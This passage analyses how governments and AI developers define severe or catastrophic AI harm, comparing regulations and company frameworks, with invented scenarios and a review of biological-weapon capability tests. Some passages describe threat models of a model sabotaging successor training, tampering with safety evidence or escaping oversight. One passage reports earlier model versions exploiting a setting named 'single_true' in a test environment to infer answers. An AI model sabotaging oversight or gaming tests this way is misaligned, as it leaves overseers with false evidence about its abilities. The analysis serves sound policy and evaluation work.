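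People would normally call a flood that kills 60 people a catastrophe. Anthropic's examples are far worse, so readers who take the word at face value may expect the policy to cover more than it does. Like the EU's definition, Anthropic's has no cutoff, so a danger can't be excluded for falling just below one, but outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had misapplied the term.

The policy is more specific in its table of thresholds, which covers four situations:

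- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this type.
- A company or government relies heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage.
- AI automates research, or greatly speeds it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

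Anthropic sets the severity threshold for new weapons at "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". It doesn't apply that threshold to known weapons, which need only have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

The sabotage threshold covers actions that lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if no one is hurt at the time. Anthropic's main example is a model used inside an AI company that influences how successor models are trained or tampers with the evidence about their safety. A casualty count would miss this kind of event, because any deaths might come years later and through a different model.

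### What Anthropic changed between versions

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and most of the recorded changes concern thresholds and safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed its policy so that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt would prompt more tests instead of automatically triggering stronger protection. It also added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it added another for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

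Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, but the 2026 table names only chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons again to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

The company has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI research. One of the two ways to reach it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.0 left unclear whether this meant twice the progress in abilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the first. In the policy's example, if better algorithms and more computation normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), which is two years' progress in one.

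Version 3.4 also covers a case in which AI tools make research much faster, but other causes slow it down by just as much, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because there would be little reason to expect progress to speed up further. The company has therefore defined this warning sign precisely, but it leaves readers to judge what counts as "catastrophic".

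The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, made a larger change to what Anthropic commits to do if it finds a catastrophic risk. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

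One of Anthropic's remaining commitments depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which is left undefined. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained". Someone who takes catastrophe to mean the collapse of global systems could accept that argument sooner than someone who also counts an attack that kills a thousand people.

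### Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The overview of the latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, says the framework addresses "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. It doesn't state how bad a risk must be to count as severe. The phrase "high-impact capabilities" also appears in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

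Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which it linked to "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Expected harm is usually the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Even after estimating both, a company would need a numerical threshold to tell whether the expected harm was severe.

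*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, judged the update an improvement overall but criticised the governance section as thin. It also said the framework still relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". A missing definition adds to that reliance, because the people who make the judgement also decide what the term means.

Meta defines its terms by listing outcomes. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of what was formerly the Frontier AI Framework, requires a catastrophic outcome to have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Meta selects these outcomes using four criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework informed its own five criteria, and the two sets are still very similar. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it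 requires a threat scenario that testers can simulate.

Some of Meta's outcomes seem less severe than its general description. Its cyber list includes attacks and scams that cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and one scenario is the ransoming of a single company. A ransom payment could be a significant loss without being devastating or irreversible. The list for chemical and biological weapons starts with "medium-impact" ones. A tester at Meta would probably rely on the specific scenarios, which describe what the model has to do, and so might examine dangers that the general description would leave out.

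By including scams, Meta's framework differs from California's law, which covers only harm from a single incident. Meta describes AI running many convincing accounts, choosing victims, talking to them over long periods and moving the money. Thousands of separate losses could add up to the outcome Meta wants to prevent.

Meta's framework leaves out harms that develop gradually or that people can partly repair. Meta calls these harms serious but assigns them to other safety processes. Outsiders can't assume that they get the same tests before a release as the harms the framework covers.

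For loss of control, Meta lists failures of the methods people use to keep AI in check, such as evaluating a model before release and overseeing it in use, instead of counting harm. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if those methods failed. OpenAI's self-improvement category and Anthropic's sabotage threshold rest on similar reasoning. Companies try to prevent the loss of a safeguard itself because a model that has escaped oversight might not have hurt anyone yet, whereas a biological attack has victims officials could count.

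Other companies' frameworks, as METR listed them in 2025, include Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Microsoft's title is easy to confuse with that of OpenAI's newer legal document. METR compared twelve companies' policies and identified thresholds at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk" as a common element.

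The table compares the wording of the companies' main documents.

| Document | Term | How the company describes the size of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Plain meaning, with existential threats and global destabilisation as examples |
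| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 2026 | Severe risk | No figure in the overview |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 | Catastrophic outcome | Large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |

### What happens when nobody defines "severe"

A missing definition of severe harm causes the most trouble when someone outside the company tries to check its reasoning. Companies increasingly present that reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company concludes in its safety case that a model can't cause severe harm, a reviewer can't judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing what counts as severe.

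Suppose a company argues that its model isn't capable of severe harm through sabotage. In 100 tests, the model never manages to disable a closely watched safety system. In another 100, it hides a small flaw in ordinary business software three times without being caught. A reviewer who defines "severe" as thousands of deaths might accept the argument, since the flaws are far from that scale. A reviewer who considers a $10 million loss to one customer severe would probably reject it, because a hidden flaw in billing software could cost that much.

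The two reviewers agree about what the model did and disagree only about which harm matters, so more tests wouldn't settle the question. The first would want tests on power grids, hospitals or weapons research, while the second would want more tests on routine programming work, where a model has many more chances to do damage.

Google DeepMind could settle how to interpret its subjective wording by choosing a figure before it runs the tests. If it waits until it has the results, it will know which interpretation lets it release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found this kind of wording across the industry.

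Defining severe harm with a number still leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's reviewers would have to estimate whether a particular ability could lead to thousands of casualties, and their estimates might differ by a factor of ten. But their disagreement would at least be about the model and the world, and evidence can help resolve it.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two documents

California requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk as the state defines it, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have one for systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote new documents to meet these requirements rather than rewriting their voluntary policies.

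Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the announcement, the company described it as the compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary and reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the document focused on the measures it considers most important and not "expand it to address every obligation we face".

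OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. The company says the two documents' definitions differ because the older *Preparedness Framework* is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and has to change as OpenAI's practices do.

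The older, voluntary framework also applies regardless of the legal thresholds for training computation. It could cover a small model that is unusually capable in biology, even if that model falls below the thresholds and so outside the legal document.

OpenAI's legal document uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk. It defines the term as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including a material contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the state's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI's definition "includes" such events without being limited to them, and the company elsewhere commits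 to cover catastrophic risks as California's act defines them.

One of OpenAI's two definitions requires thousands of victims and the other requires 50, but the thresholds that lead to action are nearly the same. In the legal document, the middle CBRN tier is the High threshold from the *Preparedness Framework*, almost word for word, and the top tier is the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore didn't need a more sensitive biology test for the lower number. The top cyber tier also matches the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

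### Risks that appear in only one of the two documents

The larger difference is in the categories. The table compares OpenAI's two documents with the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy and with the risks Anthropic listed when it announced its compliance framework.

| Risk | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, legal | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
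| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Yes, but no tiers of their own | No | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, but no tiers | No | Not listed |
| Loss of control or sabotage | Partly tracked, partly research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Yes | Not listed |

OpenAI covers harmful manipulation only in the legal document, where it uses terms close to those of the EU Code and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. It describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets no tiers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but its method for manipulation is still in the early stages.

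OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing a model before it. This is plausible, because an influence campaign depends on thousands of accounts and on how real people react, little of which can be observed in a laboratory. However, the EU Code expects signatories to define measurable tiers for all four of its named risks, including manipulation. The version OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain more than the public summary. If it doesn't, OpenAI has named the risk without setting a level at which it would have to act.

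OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons similarly. Both documents mention them, but neither sets a threshold. The company says this is because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger by itself. It also cites physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and plans to work with national security officials.

The main gap at Anthropic is cyber offence. The compliance framework covers it, but the voluntary policy sets no threshold for it. The policy's long discussion of computer security is about protecting Anthropic's models from theft, not about what a model could do to other people's computers.

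The omission is hard to reconcile with the company's proposals for legislation. In June, a month before version 3.4 of the policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that lists offensive cyber operations as one of four risks. Anthropic could argue that most cyberattacks fall short of existential threats or global destabilisation, so they belong in a legal document with a lower threshold. But OpenAI also set itself a high threshold and concluded that cyberattacks could meet it.

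Anthropic's voluntary policy, which contains its most detailed account of what each threshold should lead to, has no entry for hacking in its table. Anthropic can still cover hacking in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, because it says their threat models will include "at a minimum" those in the table. Its compliance framework also commits it to assess cyber offence.

Automated AI research is prominent in Anthropic's voluntary policy but absent from its summary of the compliance framework. California's law doesn't mention it. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress would meet the state's definition only if its developer could foresee it contributing to mass casualties or a very large loss through one of the three listed behaviours.

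### What the split means for enforcement

The companies' reasons for having voluntary policies have some merit. A voluntary policy can include ideas that are too new for a law, and a company may be more willing to promise something difficult if it won't be fined for falling short. Anthropic's policy has changed five times in 2026, and regulators might find it hard to supervise a document that changes so often.

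California law may not cover OpenAI's more ambitious promises. It requires a large developer to comply with its published frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, such as the one to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, the state couldn't clearly rely on the compliance requirement. It would probably have to argue that OpenAI had made a false or misleading statement about its risks.

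In its announcement, Anthropic praised the California law for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments when competition increases. Because Anthropic's compliance framework and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* are separate documents, that protection applies most directly to the framework. Anthropic could still weaken the policy without breaking the state's rule, although its own procedures require board approval and a public record of the changes.

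The legal documents also cover less of a model's development. OpenAI's legal document covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. The company's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in training, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra was still in training when OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, so the call for a halt came from the voluntary framework rather than the legal document.

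## How would the same event be classified under each definition?

Applying all the definitions to the same event makes some differences between them easier to see. The five events in this section are invented. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* all deal with risks, which exist before anyone gets hurt. Each event is therefore classified by whether a developer that foresaw it would have had to treat it as a systemic risk, a catastrophic risk or a severe harm.

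### Five invented events

In every case, a large developer trained the model with enough computation for the EU and California rules to apply.

- **Chemical release:** A man with a basic scientific education follows a model's advice, makes a known chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people die.
- **Linked cyberattacks:** A criminal gang chooses three companies and leaves a model to attack them by itself. Within a month it breaks into all three through the same software flaw, and each company loses $600 million.
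- **Election campaign:** A foreign group uses a model to hold personal conversations with two million voters, who think they are talking to fellow citizens. The group's candidate wins by 10,000 votes, and researchers later conclude that the campaign changed the result.
- **Chatbot deaths:** Over a year, 200 people in different places take their own lives after long conversations with the same chatbot. Investigators conclude that the conversations contributed to each death.
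- **Epidemic:** A well-funded team uses a model to design a new virus and deliberately releases it. The deaths and disruption are on the scale of COVID-19.

The table gives the most likely answers. OpenAI's column uses the April 2025 version of its framework, which the company was revising in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

| Invented event | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | OpenAI, voluntary framework | Anthropic, voluntary policy |
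|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release, 60 deaths | Yes, if weaker models couldn't have helped as much | Yes, if the help was expert-level and not already public | Too small, but OpenAI tracks the ability | Too small, but a threshold may cover the ability |
| Three cyberattacks, $600 million each | Probably | Only if they are one incident with over $1 billion of property damage | Too small, but OpenAI tracks the ability | No |
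| Changed election result | Probably | No | No | Probably not |
| 200 separate deaths | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Epidemic like COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the epidemic clearly qualifies under all four definitions. That could change if the virus had escaped by accident from a vaccine research laboratory. The EU's Code of Practice covers accidents as well as attacks, but California's definition requires help with a weapon, and lawyers could dispute whether a research virus counts as one.

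The chemical release had far fewer victims than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition. The model would still have reached the company's High threshold for helping novices, so OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before release. However, OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could seem safer than it was.

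The EU classification of the chatbot deaths is the hardest to predict. The deaths affect public health, and the Code lists public mental health among the examples that companies must consider. But the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced abilities, and people can have harmful conversations with much weaker chatbots, so the developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply. That argument would be less convincing if the deaths were linked to something new, such as a model's ability to remember a user for months and win their trust.

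A similar argument could arise over the election, but the Code lists manipulation among the four risks that signatories always assess. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues describes manipulation in a way that closely fits the invented campaign, emphasising "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Nobody would have to prove that the campaign changed the result, because the Act also covers reasonably foreseeable effects.

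OpenAI's voluntary framework no longer covers manipulation. The path from a conversation with a voter to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses caused by a bad government would be long and almost impossible to measure. Persuasiveness alone is also a poor sign of danger. In research from Cornell University and MIT cited by Fortune, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

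According to Chin, the dangers that AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum currently agree on include CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The chemical release, the cyberattacks and the epidemic fit these categories, but the election and the chatbot deaths don't. Chin recommends also considering factors such as whether a harm is intentional and whether one AI system or several cause it. This would add some slower dangers, such as a gradual loss of control. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths, and of the five events, only the epidemic is on that scale.

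### A number or general words

Every current US state bill in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, uses a high numerical threshold. A number's main advantage is that a company and a regulator can start from the same question. After the chemical release, officials could count the victims and see that there were more than 50. Under Anthropic's "plain meaning", two reasonable people could disagree about whether 60, 6,000 or 600,000 deaths would be catastrophic. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry ask developers for strong arguments instead of fixed tests, and the company acknowledges a related problem with them, that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

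Even a numerical threshold requires judgement, because SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". If the release had killed 45 people and sent 300 to hospital, most of them for one night, the classification would depend on whether at least six survivors had serious injuries. A number is also easy to misquote. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the threshold as "50 or more people", but the act requires more than 50, so an attack with exactly 50 victims wouldn't meet it.

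A more serious objection is that some harms have no natural unit of measurement. The election campaign caused no casualties or property damage, so it would fall outside California's definition even if the threshold were a single death. Lawmakers can cover such harms by adding general wording to a numerical threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did with "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That seems better than using either alone, although companies would be less certain what the general wording covers.

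Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety cases for frontier models into "hard standards", because safety cases were designed for regulation that sets goals and lets companies argue how they meet them. Their objection supports some flexibility in how companies show that their models are safe, but it is compatible with a fixed figure for the harm itself. A legislature could set the limit at 50 deaths and let developers show in different ways that their models are unlikely to cause that many.

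### One incident or accumulated harm

The three cyberattacks cost $600 million each and $1.8 billion together. SB 53 requires the damage to arise from "a single incident", a term the act doesn't define (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A prosecutor could argue that the attacks were one incident because they involved the same gang, model and software flaw, while the developer could argue that three victims and three separate break-ins made them three incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered "a scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have included these attacks.

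Counting incidents separately makes sense because a product with a billion users will eventually have some connection with more than 50 deaths, even if it is fairly safe. A law that added up every case could classify most popular chatbots as catastrophic and would no longer distinguish disasters from other harm.

It can also be hard to establish how many deaths the chatbot caused. Suppose 100 million people use it and, without it, 10 in every 100,000 would take their own lives in a year, or 10,000 people. An extra 200 deaths would be an increase of 2%, while chance alone could easily move the yearly total by 100 in either direction. Investigators would need to examine individual conversations, because the problem might not be visible in the overall figures.

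On the other hand, 200 deaths are just as serious when they happen in different places. A model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations, so harm is more likely to accumulate with AI than with a careless adviser who sees ten people a week. The developer may be the only party able to notice such patterns, and a rule that ignores them gives it less reason to look for them.

Chin's distinction between linear and non-linear risks adds to this objection. In a linear case, one cause leads step by step to one harm, as in the chemical release. In a non-linear case, small failures interact and worsen each other, so a minor disruption in a tightly connected supply chain might cause much of the system to fail. A single-incident rule suits linear cases well, but in non-linear cases it may be unclear where one incident ends and another begins.

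Lawmakers could compromise by adding up harms that share a cause and occur within a fixed period. Over 12 months, the cyberattacks would total $1.8 billion and the chatbot deaths 200, so both would pass California's severity threshold. The chatbot deaths would still fall outside the act, because it would be hard to show that the conversations amounted to murder or another listed behaviour. To cover them, lawmakers would have to change the list of behaviours as well as the counting rule.

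OpenAI's definition doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, and it doesn't set a period over which to count them. If the chatbot deaths continued at 200 a year, they would reach 2,000 after ten years, and it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether that would count as the death of "thousands".

### Property damage or wider economic loss

California counts only property losses, so it would probably include the data and money lost in the cyberattacks but not the sales a company lost during the shutdown.

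The split between property damage and lost sales can decide whether the attacks qualify, even when the total loss is the same. If each of the three companies lost $400 million in property and $200 million in sales, the property damage would total $1.2 billion, enough to qualify if the attacks were one incident. If each instead lost $200 million in property and $400 million in sales, the property damage would total $600 million, and the attacks would not qualify even as one incident.

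Property damage is easier to verify than wider economic losses, and counting only property damage keeps ordinary competition out of the definition. If a new model let customers stop paying for a rival's software, the rival might lose $2 billion in revenue. Few people would call that a catastrophe, but a definition that covered any economic loss might include it.

This argument doesn't justify excluding all lost business. A week-long failure of a payment network could cost shops $5 billion without damaging anything they own, and cyberattacks often do harm by stopping work. Lawmakers could count losses from disruption but not from competition, much as New York already excludes falls in the value of shares. OpenAI does count economic damage, but the payment failure would fall far below its threshold.

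### How much the model has to contribute

Most of these events have several causes. In the chemical release, the attacker chose to kill, a supplier sold the materials and the station may have had poor ventilation. A law that covered only harm a model caused alone would exclude nearly all misuse by people. California's "materially contribute" standard avoids this problem but doesn't specify how much help is material.

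Suppose the attacker would have had a 20% chance of success without the model and had a 30% chance with it. The model then accounts for a third of his chance of success:

share due to the model = (30% − 20%) ÷ 30% ≈ 33%

If his chance without the model had been only 2%, the share would be about 93%. Most people would call 93% material and 1% immaterial, but a company can't tell from the act whether a third is material. It would also have to estimate his chances with and without the model before the attack, using tests that cover only part of the process.

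As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, the "probable consequence" test in New York's original bill was a narrower standard for liability. Read literally, it would exclude many of the disasters such laws are meant to prevent. If releasing a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a chemical attack, the attack wouldn't be a probable consequence, even if the model supplied all the necessary expertise.

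The argument for a stricter test is that developers shouldn't be held responsible when a general tool contributes only remotely to an attack, such as by translating a road sign on the attacker's way to the station. But the word "materially" should be enough to exclude that kind of help, and a borderline mistake has fairly minor consequences while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A clearer test would matter more in a law that let officials block a model or made its developer pay the victims.

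The EU's definition treats causes differently because it requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced abilities. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 30%, but a much weaker model would have raised it to 29%. The advanced abilities add only one percentage point, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to them. California would still consider the whole ten-point increase, since its act includes no comparison with weaker models.

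### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. If a model had given the attacker a page that he could have copied from a textbook, it would have added little to the danger, and making it refuse wouldn't have stopped him.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a plan that isn't public is made up of public facts. The attacker might have found each fact in a different scientific paper, without knowing which papers to trust or how to combine them. If the model selected the facts, put them in order and corrected his mistakes, its advice as a whole probably wasn't publicly available in a similar form. A developer that checked each sentence separately could wrongly conclude that all of the advice was public.

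The exclusion also applies only to information that a model produces. It wouldn't help the developer in the cyberattack case, even if the flaw had been public knowledge for months, because the model carried out the attacks.

AI-generated text may create a loophole. If someone posts a model's dangerous instructions on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now a public source "other than a foundation model". The act doesn't settle whether the original source matters. If it doesn't, one developer's failure could make it easier for every other developer to exclude the same information.

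Company frameworks limit this problem by comparing against a fixed date. OpenAI uses 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. California sets no date, so its exclusion grows as more information becomes public. But a fixed date becomes a less realistic comparison over time, and a company may end up guarding against help that anyone can get elsewhere.

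### How likely the harm has to be

The definitions describe the severity of a harm in more detail than its likelihood. California refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and the EU to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. OpenAI looks for a "plausible" threat model. In its recommendations on weapons, Anthropic asks whether attackers would become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. None of these phrases has a percentage attached.

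Expected harm (probability times size) shows why this matters. The table compares three invented risks over one year.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Above California's casualty threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 40 deaths | 4 | No |
| 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 10 | Yes |
| 0.01% chance of 10,000 deaths | 1 | Yes |

A 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths has an expected toll of 10, while a 10% chance of 40 deaths has an expected toll of 4, so California's threshold covers the worse of the two risks. If the chance of 10,000 deaths is 0.01%, the expected toll falls to 1, but the larger event is still the only one that can qualify. The developer then has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material".

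A large disaster can warrant more concern than its expected death toll suggests. Ten thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and destabilise a government, while a society can usually recover from an attack that kills 40. But a company that gives large disasters this extra weight may put most of its effort into unlikely events and leave smaller, likelier attacks outside its framework, even though those attacks would probably kill more people over time.

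Low probabilities for individual models can also add up to a high one for the industry. If 20 models each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18%. Each developer could sincerely call its own share immaterial. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

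A complete risk threshold would have two numbers:

chance of more than *H* casualties in a year < *p*

California sets *H* at 50 but doesn't set *p*, so one developer could accept a 1% chance and another only 0.001%, and both could comply. Feakins and colleagues describe setting an acceptable level of risk as a normal step in safety engineering, alongside identifying hazards and assessing and controlling the risks. The EU Code includes a similar step but lets each company choose the level.

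Governments have a reasonable excuse for not choosing *p* yet. There is no long record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate, and two careful experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. A precise limit might favor the company with the most optimistic experts. Even so, if a company publishes its estimate and assumptions, outsiders have something to challenge, which they don't have when the standard is only the word "material".

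Companies can also decide in advance what to do when they don't know the probability. The Code's introduction recognises the importance of precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible default for something like the epidemic, where waiting for better data could be disastrous, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough to rule a danger out.

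## Which harms do companies test for, and how thoroughly?

The leading AI companies test for most of the dangers that official definitions name, but some tests resemble the real harm much more closely than others. Testers can watch a model break into a real web browser in a laboratory. For biological weapons, they rely on exam questions, planning exercises and harmless stand-ins. One company tests for election manipulation by having its model try to influence copies of itself.

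Companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Most of the examples here come from two cards from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company also offers to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1.

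The table shows which official texts call for attention to each danger and how many of twelve company frameworks listed it when METR compared them in December 2025.

| Risk category | Official texts that name it | Frameworks that listed it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Order 14110, Seoul ministers, EU Code, state laws, Paris declaration | 11 |
| Cyber offence | Orders 14110 and 14409, Bletchley declaration, EU Code, state laws (if nobody supervises the model), Paris declaration | 10 |
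| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Order 14110, EU Code, state laws, Paris declaration | 6 |
| Automated AI research | EU Code, as a cause of loss of control | 6 |
| Loss of control, including self-replication and misalignment | Order 14110, Bletchley declaration, Seoul ministers, EU Code, state laws, Paris declaration | 5 |
| Harmful manipulation | EU Code; Bletchley declaration, as disinformation | 2 |

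Anthropic's voluntary policy has since dropped out of the nuclear and cyber counts, though its separate compliance framework covers both.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers models that could help novices make a known weapon. The company believes one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind learned by doing, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI ran four such tests on Astra and compared the results with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

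| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

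The last column counts refusals as correct answers because Astra's training makes it refuse some dangerous questions that it might be able to answer. On the 60-question test, this raises the score by the equivalent of 16 questions, enough to move the model from well below the threshold to well above it. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates the model's knowledge, but it avoids mistaking refusals for a lack of knowledge.

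Astra passed three of the four thresholds on the adjusted scores, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company thinks two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. It also acknowledges that studies with people in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

The Critical threshold concerns experts who want to create something new, and its tests measure the harm less directly. In one, OpenAI used unpublished measurements of how 411 small mutations affect a well-studied human protein. The model saw about half of the measurements and had to predict the rest. Its predictions explained about 40% of the variation, against a threshold of 60%. Predicting the effects of mutations in a harmless protein is easier than designing a pathogen, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score wouldn't prove the model could design one. Astra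 scored below the threshold on all four current tests at this level. OpenAI found these thresholds difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Badly built tests can also give misleading results. OpenAI retired one in which a model had to pick out the working proteins in groups of five without being told how many worked. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that each group had exactly one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name.

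Anthropic relies more on human judgement. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with a version of the model that had fewer safeguards. They then rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few chemists and such different ratings, the exercise gives only a rough idea of the model's ability in chemistry.

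In another exercise, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace scarce expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

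Despite that result, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In an outside review of this decision, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test Anthropic used for that threshold dated from May 2026.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can't tell how near the 15-day estimate is to the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it.

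### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Most official lists include nuclear weapons, but the main public test results from 2026 concern biology. Anthropic's September card has a chapter on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear or radiological tests. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risks as an area for research.

Secrecy is the main reason companies struggle to test models on nuclear weapons. To test a model on virology, a company can hire virologists to write questions and mark the answers. People who know the right answers about nuclear weapons generally can't share them with a company, so its staff might have no way to tell whether a confident, detailed reply about weapon design was correct. A good set of questions and answers would also be dangerous. OpenAI therefore says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

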